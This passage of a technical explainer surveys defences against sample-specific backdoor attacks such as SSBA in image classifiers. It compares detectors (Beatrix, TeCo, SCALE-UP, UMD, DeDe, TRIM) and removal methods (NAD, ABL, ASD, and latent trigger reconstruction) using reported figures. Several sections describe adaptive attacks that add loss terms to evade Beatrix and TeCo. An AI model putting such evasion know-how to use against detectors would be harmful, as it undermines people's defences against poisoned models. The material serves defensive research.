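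For single images, the recall and precision imply that Beatrix flagged about 1% of the clean ones. In this test, STRIP flagged clean images more often than SSBA images, at about 24% versus 17.5%. The 2021 results had shown only that SSBA was harder for STRIP to detect than a corner patch.

These SSBA results come from ImageNet photographs, where most residuals do not activate the backdoor when added to other images. If the residuals on faces are more alike, Beatrix should detect the attack at least as well there, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

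### What Beatrix needs and how to evade it

Beatrix requires access to the network's inner layers, so it cannot protect someone who only sends pictures to a company's server and receives labels. It also requires clean images of every class. The main tests used 30 per class, though eight were enough to find the target class of the input-aware attack. Beatrix still worked when up to five of the 30 were poisoned, which is useful against SSBA because a person choosing clean images by eye could easily include a poisoned one.

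The anomaly index stops being useful if more than half of the classes are targets, because the median then comes from the infected classes. SSBA usually has a single target label, so this does not affect it in that form. Beatrix did less well in text classification, where it caught 75.2% of texts whose trigger was a newly generated sentence, with 5% false alarms.

Ma and colleagues also built an attack to evade Beatrix. To the training loss of the input-aware attack, they added a term, weighted by λ, that makes the Gram matrices of triggered images resemble those of clean images from the target class. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

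| λ | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Triggered images caught with 5% false alarms | Triggered images caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

Ma and colleagues point out that at λ = 1 the attack evades Beatrix almost completely but damages the model. An attacker would probably choose λ = 0.5 instead, where the attack still works 94.6% of the time and Beatrix, with a strict threshold, misses almost half of the triggered images. The same setting helped much less on traffic signs, where Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered images with 1% false alarms.

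An SSBA attacker controls only the data, so they could not add such a term to the victim's training loss. They could try to train the encoder so that its residuals produce a less detectable response in a network of their own, but this might not transfer to the victim's network.

### TeCo: damaging the image in fifteen ways

Liu and colleagues designed TeCo for someone who can see only the model's final label and has no clean images. It damages the image in different ways and compares how much of each kind of damage it takes to change the label.

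TeCo uses 15 common types of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. For each type, it raises the severity until the model's predicted label changes, then records that level. If the label doesn't change at any of the five levels, it records a 6. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded values.

Suppose there are only five types of corruption:

| Image | Recorded levels | Standard deviation |
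|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0.5 |
| Triggered | 1, 6, 6, 2, 6 | 2.2 |

A clean image's predicted label changes at about the same severity for each type of corruption, whereas a triggered image keeps the target label under some types and loses it under even mild forms of others. This is plausible for SSBA, since blurring could erase a faint residual that a change in brightness would leave largely intact. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network learns the backdoor as a shortcut, separately from the image's real content, so the backdoor has its own weaknesses.

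They tested TeCo on SSBA with convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, and with vision transformers, a newer design. The figures are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset | TeCo, convolutional | TeCo, transformer | STRIP, convolutional | STRIP, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.868 | 0.920 | 0.364 | 0.379 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Traffic signs | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.641 | 0.544 |
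| Tiny ImageNet | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.767 | 0.766 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.922 | 0.980 | 0.765 | 0.715 |

TeCo did well on every dataset. STRIP did worse than random guessing on CIFAR-10, which fits what Ma and colleagues found on ImageNet. The target label made little difference to TeCo. Across ten target labels on traffic signs, its AUC for SSBA never fell below 0.908.

TeCo's results also varied less than those of the frequency detector, which ranged from near-perfect to close to random guessing on SSBA in the same tests. TeCo needs no clean images.

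### TeCo's threshold, its cost and an adapted SSBA

An AUC measures only how well a detector ranks images. To flag an image, the defender must also choose a threshold, which is difficult without clean images to calibrate it. Liu and colleagues tried a threshold of 1 for every attack and dataset, and accuracy averaged about 79% over their seven attacks, compared with about 50% for guessing. On Tiny ImageNet with the convolutional network, TeCo had an average AUC of 0.969 but an accuracy of only 65%, because the threshold was in the wrong place. A few dozen clean images would probably solve much of this problem, but the defender would then lose the benefit of not needing any.

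TeCo is also slow, because it may have to query the model 75 extra times for each image. The defender can save queries by using fewer severity levels, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues then adapted SSBA to evade TeCo by adding a term to the training loss that makes the model respond to corrupted triggered images as it does to corrupted clean ones. On CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, not far above guessing. The attack success rate also fell, from 97.2% to 91.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.7% to 89.8%. Liu and colleagues stress that the evasion weakens the attack, but many attackers would accept such a modest loss.

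The same adaptation failed on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUC stayed above 0.91. On traffic signs, TeCo detected 91.1% of the adapted SSBA images and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-100, it detected 88.5% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. Like the attack adapted to Beatrix, this one requires the attacker to control training.

The false alarm rate matters because most users never submit a triggered image. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submitted images carry a trigger. At the rates for adapted SSBA on traffic signs, TeCo would catch 91 of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so about one in 15 flagged images would carry a trigger. At the rates that Ma and colleagues measured for ordinary SSBA, Beatrix would catch about 98 and raise about 99 false alarms, so about half of the flagged images would carry a trigger. The comparison is rough because the datasets and attacks differ, but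 it shows what the defender gains from access to the model's internals.

### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP, by Guo and colleagues, also needs only the model's final label. The defender multiplies every pixel value by several factors, caps the results at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the label stays the same. The label of a clean picture tends to change because the picture soon becomes overexposed, while a triggered picture tends to keep the target label. The defender therefore treats a picture as suspicious if its label hardly ever changes.

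TeCo flags images whose predicted label is robust to some kinds of change but fragile under others, while SCALE-UP applies only one kind of change and flags images whose predicted label is unusually robust to it.

Multiplying the pixel values strengthens an SSBA residual in dark areas of the image and erases it in bright ones. Suppose the encoder raises a dark pixel from 20 to 31. Multiplying by 3 gives 60 and 93, so the difference grows from 11 to 33. If the encoder raises a brighter pixel from 100 to 111, both products exceed 255 and are capped there, so the difference disappears. SCALE-UP should work better on SSBA if the classifier can recognise the trigger from the dark areas alone.

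The defender can use this method without a set of clean images, but some clean inputs also keep their labels when overexposed, which causes false alarms. A small set of clean images helps the defender correct for classes where this happens often.

### WaNet and the search inside the network

Neural Cleanse fails on SSBA partly because it looks for one change to the pixels that works on every image. A defender can still look for a single shared change, but deeper in the network. The image-warping attack WaNet shows why this might help.

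WaNet warps every image by moving its pixels slightly according to the same plan, but the residual depends on the image's content. In this simplified version with four pixels, the first pixel keeps its value and each of the others takes the value of its left neighbour.

| Image | Original values | Warped values | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 50, 50 | 10, 10, 10, 50 | 0, 0, −40, 0 |
| B | 80, 20, 20, 20 | 80, 80, 20, 20 | 0, 60, 0, 0 |

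The residuals have nothing in common, although the same operation produced them. Adding a fixed pattern to the pixels could not reproduce both.

Spectral methods also detect WaNet poorly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the frequency detector's AUC for WaNet ranged from 0.43 to 0.66, while TeCo's ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Beatrix caught 89.9% of WaNet images on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false alarm rate. Methods based on the model's response therefore appear to work for quite different kinds of varying triggers.

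In pixel space, the defender looks for a pattern d that makes f(x + d) return the target label for every image x. To search deeper, they split the network into its first layers h and the remaining layers g, and look for a d that does the same for

g(h(x) + d)

This can succeed if changes that look different in the pixels have a similar effect on the output of the first layers. In the earlier example of the rule about four even pixels, the attacker raised the number of even values in each of the two images from two to four. The pixel residuals differed, but the output of a layer that counted even values would have risen by 2 for both images. Real layers do not count even values, but they may well respond to a warp or an encoder's residual in a similarly regular way.

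### UMD: testing whether a change carries over

Xiang and colleagues use this search in UMD, which checks whether a finished model has a backdoor. They designed it mainly for attacks with several target labels, so it searches separately for each pair of source and target classes. A model with ten classes has 90 such pairs.

For each pair, the defender finds the smallest change that moves most images from the source class to the target class. A small change is not proof of a backdoor, because even a clean model may need only a small change to turn cats into dogs. UMD therefore tests whether the changes carry over. If a is one pair and b is another with source class s and target class t, then the transferability is

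T(a, b) = share of images from class s that the model assigns to t after the defender applies the change found for a

Suppose a model has a backdoor with the target label "ship". The small changes found to make it classify cats as ships and dogs as ships should both approximate the same trigger, so each should also work on the other class. In a clean model, we wouldn't expect a small change that makes the model classify cats as dogs to make it classify trucks as dogs too.

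Xiang and colleagues prove that if the attack succeeds perfectly and the search finds the best possible change, the change found for a backdoored pair carries over to another backdoored pair at least as well as to a clean pair. Real attacks and searches only come close to these conditions.

UMD then gathers the pairs whose changes carry over well to each other, and tests whether those changes are also unusually small. The threshold rises with the number of remaining pairs N, because a larger set is more likely to contain an extreme value by chance:

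θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

Here β is the accepted rate of false alarms and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In a model with ten classes and one target label, the backdoor accounts for nine of the 90 pairs, leaving 81 others. With β = 0.05, the threshold is about 3.2, whereas Neural Cleanse uses a fixed threshold of 2.

### UMD's results on SSBA

UMD correctly flagged all ten SSBA models that Xiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. But the sample is small, and a detector that misses a quarter of such models would still flag all ten about 6% of the time.

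The result also doesn't clearly support searching inside the network, because UMD may have detected SSBA either that way or with a change to the pixels. Xiang and colleagues introduced the internal search to handle WaNet and Blended, and with it they detected 90% of the Blended models. A search in pixel space could detect SSBA if SSBA's residuals share enough of a pattern, or if the model also responds to other small changes. Running both searches on the same SSBA models would show which one works.

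UMD needs full access to the model but only 10 to 20 clean images per class. It does not need the training data, examples of the trigger or a clean model for comparison. It wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 20% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, although its threshold was supposed to limit false alarms to 5%. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 models.

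UMD was weaker against a clean-label attack, where it detected six of ten backdoored models, and against attacks on a single pair of classes, where it detected eight of ten. It also tests only whether a model is backdoored, so a defender who kept using a flagged model would need another method to recognise triggered images.

### A detector for encoders without labels

GhostEncoder and similar attacks put the backdoor into a feature extractor, which doesn't output the labels that TeCo and SCALE-UP rely on. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) proposes checking whether the extractor's output still matches the image.

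One detection method trains a decoder to rebuild each image from the features the model extracts and a few small patches of the original. Suppose an attacker's trigger gives a photograph of a cat the features of an aeroplane. Because the patches show fur but the features describe an aeroplane, the decoder should produce an image clearly different from the original. A large difference between the input and its reconstruction therefore suggests that the input is poisoned.

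The decoder needs the patches because the features alone contain too little detail to rebuild even a clean picture. The patches cover only part of the image, so they should leave out much of the trigger. An SSBA-style residual covers the whole image, so each patch would still contain some of it, but the decoder will not have learned to associate the residual with aeroplanes unless its own training data contains that association.

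To use DeDe, the defender needs the extractor and a set of unlabelled pictures. The pictures can come from the extractor's own training data, even if up to about 1% of them are poisoned, or from a different source. Hou and colleagues report that DeDe outperformed earlier detectors on several attacks, including some with invisible triggers.

### Varying triggers in work from 2025 and 2026

In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) class SSBA as an "instance-specific" attack and still count such attacks among the most challenging threats. They warn that detectors that check submitted images take time and raise false alarms, and that triggers tailored to each input can evade them.

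The survey's general judgement is too pessimistic about SSBA in its original form. Abbasi and colleagues write that instance-specific attacks avoid outlier-like patterns, but Beatrix detected SSBA images because their Gram matrices were outliers. The results for Beatrix and TeCo do support the survey's advice to test defences against attackers who adapt.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, go a step further than detection and try to repair the submitted image. Their method, TRIM, needs only the model's predictions and no clean images. It works in four steps:

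1. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the picture into regions. TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, since it is probably the main object or the background.
2. TRIM removes one remaining region at a time and fills the gap with plausible content.
3. It submits each altered picture to the classifier. If the label changes, the region is suspicious.
4. It fills in all the suspicious regions of the original picture together and uses the label of the repaired picture.

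On CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%, because TRIM sometimes removes something the classifier needs. On a ten-class ImageNet subset, the average attack success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1%, but one of the five attacks had succeeded only 10.5% of the time before TRIM was applied, which is about the level of guessing.

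TRIM was weakest against the input-aware attack, the tested attack closest to SSBA. It cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.1% to 16.3%, with false alarms on 5.1% of clean images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that this attack's triggers are harder to isolate and rarely match the ones TRIM has stored from earlier images. TRIM did better against a visible trigger that varies between images but is a real object, like the dog harness. It cut that attack's success rate from 91.6% to 5.1%, with 6.2% false alarms.

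Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test SSBA, and TRIM's design does not suit it. The main experiments used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, apparently even for Blended. An SSBA residual covers the whole picture, so filling in one region leaves the rest in place, and TRIM never fills in the largest regions. The label might still change if the classifier needs most of the residual to recognise the trigger, but TRIM would have to replace much of the picture to remove the trigger. Each replacement takes about six seconds with the more realistic of its two filling methods.

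## Removing the backdoor without identifying the trigger

A detector can keep SSBA images away from a backdoored model, but the backdoor stays in the model. A defender can remove it without knowing what the trigger looks like. One option is to train the finished model further on clean images in a way that overwrites the backdoor. Another is to train a new model on the suspicious data while limiting what it can learn from the poisoned images. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested five methods on SSBA, and four of them cut its attack success rate from 100% to below 3%.

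### Repairing a finished model

The simplest repair is fine-tuning on clean images. This doesn't reinforce the backdoor, but it may not remove it either, because if the network already labels the images correctly, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change.

Neural attention distillation (NAD), which Yige Li, Xixiang Lyu and others proposed in 2021, puts more pressure on the network. Gao and colleagues ran it in two steps:

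1. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model for ten epochs (passes through the data), using clean images equal to 5% of the training set. This copy is the teacher.
2. The original backdoored model is the student. The defender trains it to label clean images correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map combines a layer's channels into one grid that shows where in the picture the layer responds most strongly.

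The loss in the second step is therefore

classification loss + β × difference between the two models' attention maps

The first step should have weakened the backdoor in the teacher. To match the teacher, the student has to change its inner layers even for images it already labels correctly. The defender needs neither a triggered image nor the target label.

β is hard to choose. Wu and colleagues found that a large value badly damages accuracy, while a small one leaves the Blended backdoor in place.

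### Unlearning what the network learns fastest

The same researchers proposed anti-backdoor learning (ABL) in 2021 for defenders who have the poisoned data and control the training. It relies on the observation that a network usually learns poisoned images faster than clean ones, so their loss drops early. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, it works as follows:

1. The defender trains on all the data for 20 epochs and sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images.
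2. Training continues for another 70 epochs to reach good accuracy.
3. For five final epochs, the defender reverses the training on the 500 images, raising their loss instead of lowering it. The network unlearns the connection between these images and their label.

If the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, there are 2,500 poisoned images, so the 500 unlearned images include at most a fifth of them. Unlearning can still remove the whole backdoor if the network recognises all the poisoned images by the same signal. So ABL's success against SSBA again suggests that the varying residuals have something in common. This is not proof, because unlearning 500 images with the same label might also make the network less likely to predict that label for any image.

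If the 500 images include clean ones, ABL makes the network unlearn correct labels. Gao and colleagues blame this for the drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.6% to 84.1% when ABL was used against WaNet.

### Two pools of training images

Gao and colleagues' own method, adaptive splitting (ASD), never trains the final model on labels it distrusts. It divides the data into a clean pool, whose labels it uses, and a polluted pool, whose labels it ignores. The loss has one part for each pool:

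L = Σ L_s(x, y) over the clean pool + λ Σ L_u(x) over the polluted pool

L_s is an ordinary classification loss. L_u needs no label and trains the network to give consistent predictions for altered copies of the same picture. The network can still learn something about trucks from a poisoned picture of a truck originally labelled "cat", but the false label that would have led it to associate the residual with "cat" is gone.

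The defender sorts the images again at every epoch, in three stages:

1. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class. Every five epochs, the defender lets in ten more per class, choosing those with the lowest loss. After 60 epochs the pool still holds only about 1,200 images.
2. For the next 30 epochs, the clean pool consists of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, whatever the class. The defender no longer has to accept a quota from the target class, where the poisoned images are.
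3. For the last 30 epochs, the defender uses a different test to recover clean images that are hard to classify.

A low loss suggests a poisoned image in ABL but a clean one in ASD. ABL trains on all the labels, so the network quickly learns the false ones, and their loss falls. ASD trains only on labels judged reliable, so a false label contradicts what the network has learned and produces a high loss.

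Unusual clean pictures also have a high loss, which is why the third stage is necessary. The defender copies the model, trains the copy for one epoch on all the data with all the labels, and checks how far the loss of each image falls. These invented numbers show the idea:

| Image | Loss before | Loss after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hard clean image | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
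| Poisoned image | 3.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The hard image and the poisoned one look alike before the extra epoch, but the copy learns the backdoor at once and the hard image slowly. The defender uses the half of the dataset with the smallest loss reductions as the new clean pool and discards the copy. Without this stage, accuracy reached only about 80%.

ASD can work even when a few of the trusted images are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it stopped all four attacks that Gao and colleagues tried when up to three of the 100 trusted images were poisoned. With four poisoned images, the Blended backdoor and a clean-label backdoor survived almost intact.

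### The comparison on SSBA

The fifth method, decoupling-based defence (DBD), first trains a feature extractor for 1,000 epochs without labels. As the GhostEncoder experiments showed, SSBA hardly works on unlabelled data. DBD then freezes the extractor and fits a final layer to all the labels for ten epochs. It uses the resulting model to pick out images that are probably clean, then trains on those images with their labels and on the rest without labels.

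To judge a defence, a defender has to weigh the drop in attack success rate (ASR) against any loss of benign accuracy (BA). Wu and colleagues combine the two in the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in BA) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, and one that removes a fully effective backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean images has a DER of 1. The table shows Gao and colleagues' results for SSBA on CIFAR-10 and the DER calculated from those results.

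| Defence | BA | ASR | BA lost, in points | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 100% | – | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 94.3% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| NAD | 89.6% | 2.7% | 4.7 | 0.96 |
| ABL | 89.2% | 1.2% | 5.1 | 0.97 |
| DBD | 83.2% | 0.5% | 11.1 | 0.94 |
| ASD | 92.4% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 0.98 |

DBD leaves the weakest backdoor but loses by far the most accuracy. The loss is unusual even for DBD, which kept accuracy between 90.6% and 92.3% against the six other attacks in the main CIFAR-10 tests. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also do not report how much the results varied over repeated runs, so the gaps between 0.5% and 2.7% may mean little.

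This time Fine-Pruning included the fine-tuning step, and Gao and colleagues tried eight pruning ratios from 20% to 90%, but it still didn't help against SSBA. Fine-Pruning also left ASRs of 77.1% for Blended and 92.8% for a clean-label attack with a fixed corner patch, so it can fail even when the trigger doesn't vary.

The figures for NAD and ABL are probably optimistic. Gao and colleagues tried eight values of β for NAD and six values of a similar setting for ABL, and reported the best results. They had the trigger, so they could measure the ASR, but a real defender would have to choose the setting without knowing whether the backdoor was gone. The settings for DBD and ASD were the same for every attack on a given dataset.

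On CIFAR-10, ABL took 53 minutes on average, ASD 2.8 hours and DBD 12.7 hours. But trying all six ABL settings would take more than five hours, longer than a single run of ASD.

None of these methods works against every attack. DBD failed against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause is the ten epochs in which DBD trains its final layer on all the labels, including the false ones.

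### Why more poison can make removal easier

Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks, including SSBA, against 16 defences on four datasets, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the images. Most defences weakened most backdoors without much loss of accuracy. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the BadNets patch was generally easy to remove, but most defences had a low defence effectiveness rating (DER) against Blended on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues report SSBA's scores only in charts and do not single it out as especially hard to remove, so a fixed overlay like Blended's can evidently be harder to remove than a trigger that varies between images.

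Most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes, and the formula understates the problem. A useless "repaired" model that gives every picture the same harmless label would have a DER of about 0.58 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.71 on Tiny ImageNet, because there was less accuracy to lose.

The DER also doesn't measure whether the model classifies triggered images correctly after the backdoor is removed. The model might stop labelling a triggered image of a truck as a cat but still not recognise the truck. Wu and colleagues found that defended models recovered the correct label most often on CIFAR-10 and least often on Tiny ImageNet.

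A higher poisoning rate did not always make the backdoor harder to remove. With defences that filter out suspicious images, including DBD, the remaining attack success rate (ASR) usually rose with the poisoning rate. With fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, it first rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning rate increased.

Wu and colleagues examined this pattern with a clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning changed little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and correcting the rest changed the network enough to disturb the backdoor. The 500 images that ABL set aside were all clean at the 5% rate and all poisoned at the 10% rate.

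If SSBA follows the same pattern, the high poisoning rates it needs also make its backdoor easier to remove.

### Small images

Gao and colleagues tested SSBA only on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues' benchmark goes no higher than 64 × 64, while the original work used 224 × 224 images. A 100-bit string would have about 10 pixels per bit at 32 × 32, compared with about 500 at 224 × 224. The encoder may therefore have to write a much denser signal into the smaller images, and a network might learn and unlearn that signal differently.

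Gao and colleagues used 224 × 224 images for their six main attacks, and some defences performed poorly. NAD lowered average accuracy from 80.0% to 64.0% on a 30-class ImageNet subset, and from 91.4% to 48.9% on faces. ABL removed the backdoors on the ImageNet subset but left an average ASR of 50.3% on faces. Only ASD did well on both, with average ASRs of 0.3% and 0.5% and no loss of average accuracy. ASD is therefore the best candidate for removing SSBA at its original image size, but it has not yet been tested in that setting.

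### Reconstructing what the trigger does inside the network

In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (November 2025) return to searching for a single shared change, but they look for it in the features that the network passes to its final layer. This trigger-activated change is the difference between these features with and without the trigger. A defender who knew it could train the network to ignore it, but measuring it directly requires triggered images.

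The method estimates the change from clean images. Let x̂ᵢ be the features of clean image i, and w_k the final layer's weights for class k. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest vector s_k that moves every image into that class:

minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(x̂ᵢ + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Each condition requires class k to score at least as high as class j, ignoring the constant terms of the final layer. For each j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a model with ten classes needs nine conditions per search. The problem is convex, so the search, unlike Neural Cleanse, cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

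A backdoor should make the target class unusually easy to reach. The defender therefore compares the lengths of the vectors and flags a class whose vector is far shorter than average. They then fine-tune the model with the loss

ℓ(f(x), y) + β ℓ(f̂(x̂ + s_p), y)

where p is the flagged class and f̂ is the final layer. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second teaches the network to give the correct label even when its features shift as the trigger would shift them.

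Iwahana and colleagues did not test SSBA, but three of their six attacks have triggers that Wu and colleagues class as sample-specific: WaNet, the input-aware attack and LIRA, which trains its trigger together with the model. The defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The method identified the target class in all 18 backdoored models in the main tests. These are the ASRs before and after removal on CIFAR-10:

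| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 10.9% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | 98.8% | 0.4% |
| LIRA | 100% | 0.1% |

The fixed patch was the hardest to remove, while the three varying triggers almost disappeared. Triggers with different pixels can apparently cause similar changes in the final features. Removal could therefore plausibly work against SSBA, since its residuals also seem to share a signal.

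Average accuracy over all six attacks fell from 93.7% to 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 58.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The method's advantage is that it did well on all three datasets. One competing method had a higher average DER on CIFAR-10 and another had a higher one on traffic signs, although Iwahana and colleagues describe their method as consistently superior.

Knowing the target label helped but was not essential. When the defender used the vector of a randomly chosen class at each training step, the average ASR still fell below 5% on every dataset. The main drawback was lower accuracy, which on Tiny ImageNet was five points below the result with the correct class.

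The method assumes a single target class, which suits SSBA. A suitable vector is guaranteed to exist only if there are more features than conditions. ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last layer, enough for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet but not for the 1,000 classes of full ImageNet.

The same tests also cast doubt on Fine-Pruning's poor record. Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs after pruning, and on CIFAR-10 this reduced the success rate of WaNet to 0.8% and of the input-aware attack to 0.3%. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs and measured 98.6% and 98.1%. The two teams also used different poisoning rates, 10% and 5%, and may have used different versions of the attacks. Still, longer fine-tuning might lower the 100% success rate that SSBA kept after Fine-Pruning.

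### How far the test results carry over

Abad and colleagues showed in their November 2025 review that defences which work on small datasets often fail on large ones. More than 73% of the papers they examined used MNIST's handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 for testing, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. About 5% reported the defence's running time.

They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with five attacks, not including SSBA. NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100, but it left an average ASR between 20% and 33%, depending on the poisoning rate. On the full ImageNet, both NAD and ABL reduced accuracy to almost nothing. Only Metasift, which selects clean data before training, kept accuracy high there and the ASR at about 1% or less.

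Abad and colleagues left every defence at its default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimates some of them. For NAD and ABL, Gao and colleagues instead reported results at the best settings. A careful defender without access to the trigger would probably get results in between.

When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied greatly for more than half of the defences. A low rate in one run is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work in the next.

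Only about 58% of the reviewed papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Wang, Li and Wong (2026) report in *DSA* that some newer sample-specific triggers can survive both fine-tuning and pruning.
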